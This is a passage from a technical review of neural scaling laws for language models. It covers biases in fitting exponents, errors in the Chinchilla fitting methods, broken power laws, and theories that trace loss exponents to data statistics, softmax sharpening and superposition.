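Suppose the true relation is L = E + K·C^(−γ). The slope of L is −γ·K·C^(−γ)/C, and K·C^(−γ) is equal to L − E. Multiplying the slope by C/L gives the slope on logarithmic axes, so the local exponent of the total loss is

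γ·(L − E)/L

Leaving out E therefore multiplies the exponent by the reducible share of the loss. The refitted formula gives these values when model size and data are in the best proportion:

| Compute (operations) | Reducible loss, L − E | Total loss, L | (L − E)/L | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.67 | 3.49 | 0.48 | 0.085 |
| 10^21 | 0.49 | 2.31 | 0.21 | 0.038 |
| 10^24 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 0.013 |

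A straight line through the first two points on logarithmic axes has an exponent of 0.060, close to the value OpenAI reported, although the formula's own exponent is 0.178. At 10^24 operations, the line predicts a loss of 1.52, well below the irreducible loss of 1.82. When Pearce and Song simulated the whole OpenAI procedure, including its count of compute, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069.

Real models show the same bias. When Barkeshli and colleagues left the constant out of a fit to six models from the Pythia series, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two and the squared error was almost ten times as large.

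Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the loss must eventually level off because language is partly unpredictable, and they found a contradiction in their own fits. Their formula for compute had the loss falling as C^(−0.050). But under their recommended split, the data grew so slowly that their formula for data allowed the loss to fall no faster than C^(−0.03). The two lines cross at about 10^24 operations and a trillion parameters, so Kaplan and colleagues expected the laws to fail at or before that point, though they considered these numbers uncertain by a factor of ten either way. The crossing point also depended on exponents that later turned out to be biased.

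### Errors in fitting the formula

The fitting method can change the exponent even when the fit includes the constant and counts every parameter. The third DeepMind method gave 0.46, with an 80 percent interval of 0.454 to 0.455, which excludes the results of the other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published formula did not describe the reconstructed data well, and they traced the problem to an optimizer that stopped too early. Their refit gives 0.51, in line with the other methods. For Gopher's compute budget, the original fit gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, while the refit gives about 72 billion, close to Chinchilla's 70 billion.

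The parabola method has a different problem. On an isoFLOP curve, the loss rises at a rate set by α as the model gets too small and at a rate set by β as it gets too large. Unless α and β are equal, the curve is lopsided, so the lowest point of a symmetric parabola fitted to it misses the true minimum. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on noise-free artificial data in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. With the published DeepMind exponents, the coefficient was wrong by 4.1 percent when model sizes ranged from one-sixteenth to 16 times the best size, and by 0.3 percent when they ranged from half to double.

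These tests recovered the correct exponent because the parabola fit misestimated the best model size by the same factor at every compute budget, which changes only the coefficient. However, the tests centered each set of model sizes on the true best size, which a researcher does not know in advance. If the sizes are too large at some budgets and too small at others, the error varies with compute and changes the exponent too.

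Czech and colleagues then reanalyzed the isoFLOP data for Llama 3, Meta's language model with 405 billion parameters. The parabola method recommended about 60 percent more tokens than a direct fit of the loss formula. They estimated that following this recommendation would waste 6.5 percent of the training budget, or $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. The two methods agreed closely after they removed runs that were badly off-center and budgets where the curve hardly bent. The 6.5 percent is an estimate that depends on the two-variable formula used in the direct fit, which Barkeshli and colleagues criticize. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size in the DeepMind data separately, the exponent for data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, although the formula assumes a single value.

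Readers often cannot check for such errors. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and recorded what each reported.

| Information | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

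Fifteen papers did not explain how they counted parameters or compute. In Pearce and Song's experiment, that choice changed the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74. Most papers that reported the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50. Without these details, a paper's exponent is hard to compare with any other.

### Curves with breaks

If a single power law does not fit, a researcher can join several together. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for doing this smoothly. With one break, it is

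y = E + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is an error or loss, and x is the quantity being scaled. When x is far below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the reducible part falls with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. A smaller f makes the break sharper. Each further break adds a factor and three constants.

Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on larger scales than those used to fit it. It extrapolated most accurately on 69 percent of image-classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks, compared with 14 and 10 percent, respectively, for the next-best formulas. Accurate extrapolation is better evidence than a close fit, because extra constants can always improve a fit, as the quadratic term did for metabolic rates, and with enough breaks the formula can match any smooth curve. But in most of the tests, the fitted points already included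 part of a break, so the formula mainly had to predict how a visible bend would continue.

A smoothly broken power law cannot predict a sharp break that lies beyond the data. Suppose c₁ = 1 and the largest training run reaches half the scale at which the break occurs. If the break is gradual (f = 1), the factor that represents it is 0.67 at that run, so the reducible error is a third lower than the first power law alone would predict. If the break is sharp (f = 0.1), the factor is 0.9999, and a difference of one part in ten thousand would be too small to detect amid the random variation between training runs. Many different values of the break's scale d and the change in exponent c₁ would then fit the data equally well.

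In an experiment with four-digit addition, the error began to fall much faster at a training set of about 415 examples. Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only when they included runs with at least 720 examples, which is past the break. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points up to 415. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a break that is sufficiently sharp and far enough beyond the largest run.

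### Forecasts that survive a wrong exponent

Loss forecasts have held up better than the exponents. Porian and colleagues tuned their training settings and fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of their smaller runs. They then trained a 901-million-parameter model with several times as much compute as any run used in the fit, and its loss of 2.943 fell within the predicted trend. The same kind of curve extrapolated poorly in their other setups, so the smooth trend depends partly on good tuning at every model size.

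A loss forecast can also be right because errors cancel. In the imitation of the OpenAI setup, poor settings made the losses of small models too high, which raised the curve of loss against compute. Leaving out the output layer made their compute look too low, which shifted the curve to the left. The resulting curve almost coincided with the fully corrected one, even though the exponents for the best model size were about 0.85 and 0.5, respectively. An accurate loss forecast therefore did not guarantee a good choice of model size for a given amount of compute.

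Small errors in that advice do little harm because the loss changes little near the best size. For Llama 3, a 60 percent difference in the number of tokens corresponded to an estimated 6.5 percent of the compute. The error in the OpenAI exponent did more harm because developers extrapolated it over several orders of magnitude.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a newer formula for limited data, in which making a model larger than a certain size raises the lowest loss it can reach, even with unlimited compute. In the DeepMind formula, a larger model can always reach a lower loss if there is enough compute to train it. When data are plentiful, the two formulas give nearly the same loss for models close to the best size, so experiments in that range would not distinguish them.

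The exponent relating the best model size to compute is not fixed at 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best size grew more slowly at their highest budgets. The isoFLOP fit for Llama 3 implies an exponent of about 0.46. Barkeshli and colleagues found 0.42 in preliminary experiments with a different rule for setting initial weights and learning rates as networks get wider. Porian and colleagues cite two theoretical studies that derive exactly 0.5 in simplified models. That value agrees with several careful measurements, but the agreement would be stronger evidence for the theories if they also predicted how much the exponent changes when the training rule changes. Pearce and Song tested a similar prediction about how parameters are counted. They calculated that leaving out the embeddings would raise the exponent to between 0.74 and 0.78, and it rose to 0.74 in the models they then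 trained.

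## Loss curves explained by power laws in the data

After correcting for counting and tuning, researchers still have to explain why a scaling exponent has the value it does. A common answer is that the data determines the exponent, while the network's design mainly affects the coefficient. There is some evidence for this. Kaplan and colleagues found similar exponents for transformers and for an older kind of language model. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) reports that switching to a different set of images, or adding noise to the images, strongly changed an image classifier's exponent, but merging the categories it had to tell apart did not.

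Of the two resources, network size and training data, only the scarce one has an exponent that depends on the data. If a network's size is fixed and its training set keeps growing, the loss approaches a floor set by the network's size. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/D for any data, where D is the size of the training set. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling. Scaling with the scarce resource while the other is plentiful is called resolution-limited, and its exponent is usually below 1. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) points out that both kinds occur together in linear models, where the scarce resource has a data-dependent exponent and the other has an exponent of 1. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says that resolution-limited scaling has at least three proposed explanations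 and that its causes are poorly understood.

### Manifolds, spectra and skills

Specifying a small color image takes about 3,000 numbers, but realistic images vary in far fewer ways. They lie on or near a curved surface, called a manifold, whose dimension d is much lower than 3,000. To explain loss curves, *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a network divides this surface into small regions and fits a simple function in each.

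1. Covering the surface with regions of width s takes about s^(−d) regions. Each region needs its own parameters, so N is proportional to s^(−d).
2. Networks built from the common ReLU unit compute functions made of straight pieces. A straight piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s².
3. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of this error, which is s⁴.
4. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d), the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

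For d = 8, the exponent is 0.5. Halving the width of the regions then takes 256 times as many parameters and divides the loss by 16. Bahri and colleagues apply similar reasoning to data. The distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data should also be about 4/d.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate networks with random weights and 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighboring points in the trained network's last hidden layer, and found that it was close to 4 divided by the measured exponent. They also combined a function of about three dimensions with one of about five. The dimension of the combined data was roughly the sum of the two, but the exponent matched the larger component alone, as they had predicted for a network that learns the two parts separately.

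Real data gave weaker support. The formula fitted a simple classifier of small color photographs well, but the power laws on three other image sets were less clear. For language, Sharma and Kaplan used the OpenAI exponent of 0.076, which implies a dimension of about 53. The dimension they measured in GPT-2 was at least 90. The theory allows exponents larger than 4/d when the data have a special structure, so this result is consistent with it, but any exponent above 0.044 would have been consistent too. The measured dimension also depends on the sample. The tokens of a single passage gave a dimension of only about 7, which would imply an exponent of at least 0.57. The OpenAI exponent also came from a fit without an irreducible loss. The refitted DeepMind exponent of 0.348 implies a dimension of about 11, which is much further from 90.

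The spectral explanation comes from linear models, which have a fixed list of features and learn only how much weight to give each. Very wide neural networks can behave this way. The eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, called its spectrum, measure how much the data vary in each direction. Suppose the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−(1+a)). A model with N parameters can capture roughly the N directions with the largest eigenvalues. The loss from the rest is proportional to the sum of i^(−(1+a)) over i > N, which is close to N^(−a)/a, so the loss falls with exponent a as N grows. It falls with the same exponent as the number of training examples, D, grows, because D examples provide D equations, enough to determine about D weights.

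Bahri and colleagues confirmed this in linear models whose features came from random networks applied to handwritten digits. They also connected it to the manifold explanation, since a is proportional to 1/d for smooth features on a d-dimensional surface. However, language models learn their features during training, so a spectrum fixed in advance may not describe them.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume instead that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. Each quantum is either learned or not, and the network learns the most frequently useful ones first. The probability p_k that a randomly chosen prediction requires the k-th quantum is proportional to k^(−(a+1)).

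- If the network has learned the first n skills, the reducible loss is proportional to the sum of p_k over k > n, which is roughly n^(−a)/a.
- If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so the exponent for model size is a.
- If learning a skill takes τ examples of it, the last skill learned satisfies D·p_n = τ. Then n is proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), and the exponent for data is a/(a+1).

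With a = 0.5, for example, learning twice as many skills takes twice as many parameters but 2.8 times as much data, and the exponent is 0.5 for parameters and 0.33 for data. Zhao and Ren's feature model has the same data exponent when a feature's contribution to the loss is proportional to its frequency.

Michaud and colleagues built a training set to these specifications, with 500 subtasks and a = 0.4. Each subtask was to decide whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, but the average loss still followed power laws, as the mechanism predicts. Not all the exponents matched the formula, even though the data was designed for it. For the number of training steps, the observed exponent was about 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29, because rare subtasks took less extra training than expected.

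To test the theory on language, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each would change the weights of a small model, and treated each group as a skill. Given how loss fell with size in the Pythia models, the theory predicts that group size should fall with rank with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows values of a from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes most exponents reported for language. On the artificial subtasks, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

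The theories also disagree about how the exponents for data and model size are related, which is easier to test. The manifold and spectral explanations predict that the two are equal, while the quantization model predicts a smaller exponent for data. Michaud and colleagues noted that the published DeepMind exponents, about 0.34 for size and 0.285 for data, were slightly closer to their prediction than to equality, though they considered the evidence across studies too messy to decide. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is closer to equality, with exponents of 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data. For that size exponent, the quantization model predicts 0.258 for data.

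### Predicting an exponent from the statistics of text

None of these tests predicted a language model's exponent from measurements of the text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) makes such a prediction for when the amount of data, rather than model size or compute, limits performance. Its theory uses two properties of the text.

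The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the reader sees more of the preceding text. Let H_n be the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the gap between H_n and its limit H_∞, the irreducible loss, shrinks as n^(−γ). The second is how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. For every pair of tokens, they compare how often the two occur n positions apart with how often this would happen by chance. The results form a matrix, and its largest singular value, which measures the strongest correlation at that distance, falls as n^(−β).

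The exponent follows in three steps.

1. A frequency estimated from D tokens has a random error proportional to D^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n stands out from this noise only if n^(−β) is larger than D^(−1/2), up to a constant.
2. The network can therefore use preceding text only up to a distance n*, its prediction horizon, which is proportional to D^(1/(2β)).
3. If the network quickly learns to make good use of everything within the horizon, its loss is close to that of a perfect predictor that sees n* tokens. The reducible loss is then proportional to (n*)^(−γ), or D^(−γ/(2β)).

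The exponent for data is therefore γ/(2β), and neither γ nor β is fitted to the curve of loss against data. With the values for simple stories in the table below, doubling the horizon takes 3.4 times as much data and removes 20 percent of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much data.

The third step depends on the network. If the error from imperfect use of tokens within the horizon falls as D^(−δ), the loss falls with the smaller of the exponents δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods, which use fixed features, to learn too slowly for the formula to apply.

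They tested the theory on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They could obtain β by counting pairs of tokens. They could not obtain γ by counting, because almost every long context is unique, so they trained models on increasing amounts of text and recorded the loss separately for each context length. For short contexts, these losses approached a limiting curve, and the slope of that curve gave γ. Different kinds of transformer, a non-transformer network and a method based on counting sequences gave consistent curves.

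They then trained transformers from scratch on subsets of different sizes, tuning the settings for each and checking that a larger model would not do better. The table gives predictions with one standard error and observed exponents as 95 percent intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decline of uncertainty, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Decline of correlations, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
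| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Observed, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | No data |

The theory also predicts a data collapse, in which the loss curves for all context lengths n fall on one curve after rescaling. The model needs about n^(2β) training tokens before it can use context at distance n, so the rescaling involves dividing the amount of data by n^(2β), as well as multiplying the loss for contexts of length n by n^γ. The rescaled curves nearly coincided in both collections. In the main TinyStories experiments, they matched visibly less well for values of β outside its measured range. The collapse supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the exponent does, because it tests how the loss changes at each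 distance as well as on average.

Llama-style models trained on TinyStories were an exception. Their curves collapsed best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. Putting 0.65 into the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the loss of these models fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

They also checked the assumption that networks learn quickly within the horizon. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, they looked only at training sets at least ten times larger than needed to detect the correlations. The remaining error fell faster than D^(−0.185) at every context length, as the theory requires.

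### Where the statistics of language come from

Explaining the loss curve with γ and β leaves γ and β themselves unexplained. The assumption about γ is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text and found that their uncertainty kept falling until they had seen about 100 letters. Wolfgang Hilberg later reinterpreted these results to argue that the total uncertainty of a text grows as the square root of its length. The modern form of the hypothesis is that the total uncertainty of a text of n tokens is a constant times n, plus a part that grows as n^b, with b between 0 and 1. The gap between the uncertainty of each additional token and its limit then shrinks as n^(−(1−b)), so γ is 1 − b.

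In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested the hypothesis on much longer texts. They used four open language models with up to 70 billion parameters to measure how much one stretch of text helps predict the next stretch of equal length. For 500 books and 500 scientific documents, this amount grew approximately as a power law over three orders of magnitude in length, with an exponent b of 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents. When they varied the two lengths separately, the curves also collapsed onto a single curve after rescaling. The models' probabilities only approximate the true ones, but different models gave similar results.

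The law did not hold for computer code or for mathematical proofs written for the checker Lean. In both, the benefit of doubling the context stayed flat or rose at first and then declined, so no single power law described it. If Cagnetta and colleagues' argument applies to code, the loss of a model trained only on code should not follow a single power law either.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives scaling from word frequencies without using the decline of correlations. Its main example is an artificial text in which each token gives the number k of a fact and the fact's value, a 0 or 1 that was chosen by a coin flip and stays the same each time the fact appears. Fact k appears with probability proportional to k^(−1/b), a form of Zipf's law.

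1. After t tokens, most facts with a probability above 1/t have appeared. The number of distinct facts therefore grows as t^b. For words, this slow growth of vocabulary is called Heaps' law.
2. The first mention of each fact contains one bit that no reader could have predicted, and later mentions contain none. The total uncertainty therefore includes a part that grows as t^b, as Hilberg's hypothesis requires.
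3. A model trained on t tokens cannot know the facts it has not seen. New facts appear at a rate proportional to t^(−(1−b)), so the reducible loss cannot fall faster than this. By a similar argument, a model that can store only n bits has a reducible loss of at least about n^(−(1−b)/b).

Setting 1/b equal to a + 1 turns these into the exponents of the quantization model. For more general texts, Dębowski proves only lower limits on the loss, which imply upper limits on the exponents. Takahira and colleagues had used a compression program to estimate b at about 0.8, which limits the exponents to 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size. The OpenAI exponents, 0.095 and 0.076, are within these limits but two to three times smaller. The refitted DeepMind exponents, 0.366 and 0.348, exceed them. The newer estimates of b by Lufkin and colleagues would raise the limit for data to between 0.34 and 0.44,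 and the limit for size to more than 0.5, so the conflict may come from the old estimate. The theory cannot exclude much until researchers agree on b.

The first step has a similar problem. The exponent for data is 1 minus the inverse of the Zipf exponent, so it is 0.05 for a Zipf exponent of 1.05 and 0.2 for one of 1.25. Word frequencies have an exponent close to 1 and do not follow an exact power law, so the prediction depends on a small departure from 1 that is hard to measure. The prediction also needs the frequencies of facts, not words. Of the work discussed here, the rough clustering by Michaud and colleagues comes closest to counting those.

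Dębowski concludes that the remaining task is to explain Hilberg's hypothesis and suggests two explanations. Texts may describe a world with an unlimited supply of independent facts, or the forms of words may be so arbitrary that a reader has to learn each new one separately. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) models a grammar as a set of randomly weighted rules that expand a symbol into two others until only words remain. Typical grammars of this kind produce Zipf's law, Heaps' law and, with some further assumptions, the way uncertainty falls as the context gets longer. Explaining several laws at once is better evidence than explaining Zipf's law alone, which many rival accounts can do. However, De Giuli estimates the grammars' parameters from the word statistics of real languages, and these estimates still need testing against something other than word counts.

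Images and other data also produce power laws, which a theory of language would not explain. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) proposes a more general source, based on percolation. Brill represents all possible inputs as points on a lattice and connects neighboring points if the same function gives the right answer for both. If the connections are random, there are three cases.

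- At the percolation threshold, the connected clusters have a power-law distribution of sizes. Each cluster is a separate skill, as in the quantization model.
- Below the threshold, the largest clusters are missing, but the distribution of the rest has the same exponent.
- Above the threshold, one cluster dominates, and the network has to learn a single function on a single surface, as in the manifold theory.

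The critical exponents are the same for all data with six or more dimensions, and they fix a at 1. For a network that learns each cluster's function easily, the predicted exponents are 1 for model size and 1/2 for data. These are well above the values for language models, although Brill measures size in effective degrees of freedom and leaves open how to convert these into parameters. Brill tested the theory only on artificial data generated from the percolation model. The theory's main contribution so far is to show how one assumption about data can lead to either of two earlier theories that had seemed to compete.

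### Applying the four questions

The evidence that these relations are power laws rather than other smooth curves is uneven. For the decline of uncertainty, Lufkin and colleagues have data spanning a factor of 1,000, and their curves collapse onto one another. In the WikiText experiment, the central estimate of γ comes from only three context lengths, because the losses at longer ones had not settled. Cagnetta and colleagues do not compare their loss curves with rival formulas.

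Cagnetta and colleagues also fit straight lines to the total loss on logarithmic axes, without subtracting the irreducible loss, both to obtain γ and to measure the observed exponents. This lowers both slopes, so much of the error may cancel when they compare the two. However, 0.185 and 0.141 are slopes over the tested range and should not be compared with the 0.366 in the refitted DeepMind formula. The observed slope for TinyStories declines as the fit includes larger training sets. Neglecting the irreducible loss would cause such a decline, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect one because the limited context length should start to matter as the horizon approaches it.

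Their result is the best available prediction of the exponent for language from something measured independently. The prediction could have failed, but it came out close for two different collections. However, γ is not fully independent of the networks, because it is calculated from the losses of trained models. It does use how those losses vary with context, not with the amount of data. The prediction is also less precise than it looks. A 95 percent range for the WikiText prediction would be about 0.09 to 0.19, which includes the exponent for TinyStories.

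Experiments that vary the supposed cause have mainly used artificial data. Sharma and Kaplan varied the dimension, and the exponent changed with it. In natural text, the comparison between TinyStories and WikiText is in the predicted direction, but the two collections differ in many ways. A stronger test would be to shuffle the sentences or paragraphs of one collection, measure γ and β again, and predict the new exponent before training any models on the result. The data cannot be the whole explanation, because Barkeshli and colleagues obtained a power-law loss from data without power laws, and changing the training method can also alter an exponent. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues accounts for the effect of training through δ.

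Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures form a universality class with the same exponent on the same text. To belong to the class, an architecture must have δ larger than γ/(2β), but so far researchers can check this only by training the network. Architectures outside the class may do better. In an artificial hierarchical language, convolutional networks needed less data than the argument about pairs of tokens implies, because they automatically apply what they learn at one position to others.

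The theories predict where a power law ends. In the quantization model, it ends when the network has learned every skill. In the manifold theory, the largest network that still follows the law grows exponentially with d, which would explain why language models have followed a power law for so long. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the power law to fail when the horizon reaches the longest context the model can read.

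Their experiments reached a horizon of only a few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences. Extending it from 30 tokens to 10,000 would take nearly 30,000 times as much data if β stayed at 0.88, but β may change. In WikiText, correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond, and the prediction of 0.141 uses only the first. Once there is enough training data to push the horizon past 32 tokens, the exponent of the loss should increase if correlations decline more slowly beyond that point and decrease if they decline faster. Researchers could measure this later decline by counting pairs of tokens and calculate the new loss exponent before training a model large enough to show it.

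## Loss curves that are power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues used random walks on random graphs as data without power laws and still obtained power-law losses. Power laws in the data therefore cannot explain every power-law loss curve.

### Random walks on random graphs

The training data came from random walks on a graph of 8,192 nodes, joined at random by 53,292 links. Most nodes had close to the average of 13 neighbors, so the graph had no hubs. Each walk started at one node and moved repeatedly to a neighbor, with every neighbor equally likely. Two-layer transformers learned to predict the next node, with each node serving as a token and each walk as a short text. Correlations along these walks fade exponentially, and neither the node frequencies nor the transition probabilities follow a power law.

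The reducible loss nevertheless fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 as the networks grew and 0.75 as the training data grew. These fits had squared errors 7 and 24 times smaller, respectively, than the best exponential fits. On a larger graph, with 50,000 nodes, the errors were only 3 and 8 times smaller.

A counting argument explains why more data should help in this way. The simplest way to learn a random walk is to count how often each node follows every other node.

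1. Estimating the probabilities of k outcomes from n observations adds about (k − 1)/(2n) to the loss.
2. A node with k neighbors that makes up a fraction p of the data provides n = p·D observations, so its added loss is (k − 1)/(2pD).
3. The node also accounts for a fraction p of the predictions. Multiplying by p gives (k − 1)/(2D), so the node's frequency cancels out.
4. Summing over all nodes gives (2 × links − nodes)/(2D), which is about 49,000/D for this graph.

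Rare nodes are harder to learn but contribute less to the loss, and the two effects cancel exactly. The exponent is therefore 1 for any graph, with or without power laws. This is the variance-limited scaling that Bahri and colleagues already derived for data of any kind, which makes a power law in D less surprising here. The argument involves no network, so it does not explain the power law in model size. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger networks may let training reach a low loss in fewer steps. They also point out that power laws might develop in a network's internal activity even when the data have none, in which case a version of the older explanation could still hold.

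The exponents varied a good deal with the data.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Scale-free graph, 8,192 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Word pairs with the frequencies of English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
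| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| English web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Giving the graph a power-law distribution of links hardly changed the exponent for data, which was 0.74 instead of 0.75. This is evidence against inheritance, at least for random walks. But counting predicts an exponent of 1 for every random graph, and the measured values range from 0.68 to 1.36. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the results for random graphs depended on careful tuning, and that nearly all their exponents changed with the range of points they fitted.

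In the lower half of the table, the exponent for model size falls as the data become more like natural language. The experiments therefore don't show that the data have no effect on the exponents of language models, which are much smaller than those of most of the graphs.

### A one-third law from the softmax

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that does predict a small exponent. It depends on the softmax, which turns logits, the network's raw scores for the possible next tokens, into probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. To make one token nearly certain, the network therefore has to put its logit far above the others.

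Let β be the standard deviation of the logits, which measures how sharp the output is. Suppose the network already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to increase β toward a much larger target value. Its loss then falls as follows.

1. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits, divided by β. The probability of the runner-up is e^(−βg) times that of the leader. The network is therefore almost certain of the right answer except when g is smaller than about 1/β.
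2. If such near-ties occur at a steady rate as g approaches zero, their share of all inputs is proportional to 1/β.
3. Each near-tie adds a roughly fixed amount to the loss, so the reducible loss is c/β, where c is a constant.
4. The slope of this curve is −c/β². Training by gradient descent changes β in proportion to the slope, so β grows at a rate proportional to 1/β².
5. It follows that β³ grows in proportion to training time. β then grows as time^(1/3), and the loss falls as time^(−1/3).

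Doubling β halves the reducible loss but takes eight times as much training time. Training time here is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, which Liu and colleagues call dynamic time. With a constant learning rate, it is proportional to the number of steps and, if the network trains on each text only once, to the amount of data.

The derivation requires that the right answers be sharply peaked, that the data include ambiguous cases, and that training follow the gradient without too much noise. For example, "my favorite pet is a" is ambiguous because "dog" and "cat" may be about equally likely to come next. If near-ties instead became rarer in proportion to g, the loss would be proportional to 1/β², and the same steps would give an exponent of 1/2. An artificial data set with few near-ties could therefore test the mechanism directly.

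The theory also predicts that the power law holds only while β is well above a threshold and well below its target. The threshold is √(2 ln n) for n possible outputs with independent, normally distributed logits. Near the target, the loss falls exponentially, as it does throughout training when the right answers are not peaked.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a one-layer network with 128 outputs that learned to imitate another network of the same kind. When the target was sharp, the loss fell as a power law with an exponent close to 1/3. The exponent stayed at about 1/3 when they gave the data power laws with exponents from 0 to 2. When they removed the softmax and trained on squared error, the loss did depend on the data. It fell exponentially when the data had no power law, and as a power law with an exponent near 1/2 when the data had an exponent of 2. This is strong evidence because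 they changed both proposed causes and got the predicted result each time, though only in a very simple network.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) used saved checkpoints from four Pythia language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted each model's loss with a constant plus a power of dynamic time and found exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. The 11 checkpoints fitted for each model span nearly three orders of magnitude in dynamic time, but at an exponent of 1/3 this is slightly less than one order of magnitude in reducible loss. Each fit also has its own constant, which can absorb departures from a power law.

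Two details fit the original mechanism less well. First, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the threshold for β is about 4.6, and Liu and colleagues estimate that the target for language is at least 6.9. If the target is close to that minimum, β has almost no room to be well above the threshold and well below the target. In the one-layer experiments, the target was as high as 577. Second, the Pythia models' outputs stopped getting sharper partway through training, while the loss kept falling at about the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights, which their derivation does not cover.

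In a follow-up paper, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) attribute the power law to a different softmax, the one each attention head in a transformer uses to weight earlier tokens. In small models with two softmaxes, they found an exponent of 1/3 whenever at least one softmax had to become sharp. In the Pythia models, the logits of some attention heads kept growing roughly as time^(1/3) after the output logits had stopped growing.

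They then trained a model with 160 million parameters to match another model's logits using a squared-error loss, which bypasses the output softmax. The output's sharpness leveled off, but some attention heads kept getting sharper, and late in training the loss still had an exponent of about 1/3. This is good evidence that the output softmax is not the only cause. It also weakens the original paper's argument that the Pythia exponents of 0.31 to 0.37 support the output softmax as the cause, because an explanation based on attention fits them equally well.

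### Width, depth and a proposed universality class

The one-third law is about training time. Two other proposals explain why larger networks do better, and they treat width and depth separately. A network's width, m, is how many numbers it uses to represent each token at each layer. Its depth, ℓ, is its number of layers.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, with a width of at most a few thousand. In an m-dimensional space, at most m directions can all be perpendicular to one another. A model can represent more than m features if it lets their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap means that when one feature is active, the model also picks up a faint false signal for the others.

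The geometry determines how fast this interference shrinks. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so its average squared overlap with a randomly chosen direction is 1/m. If the loss is proportional to the squared interference, doubling the width m halves the loss.

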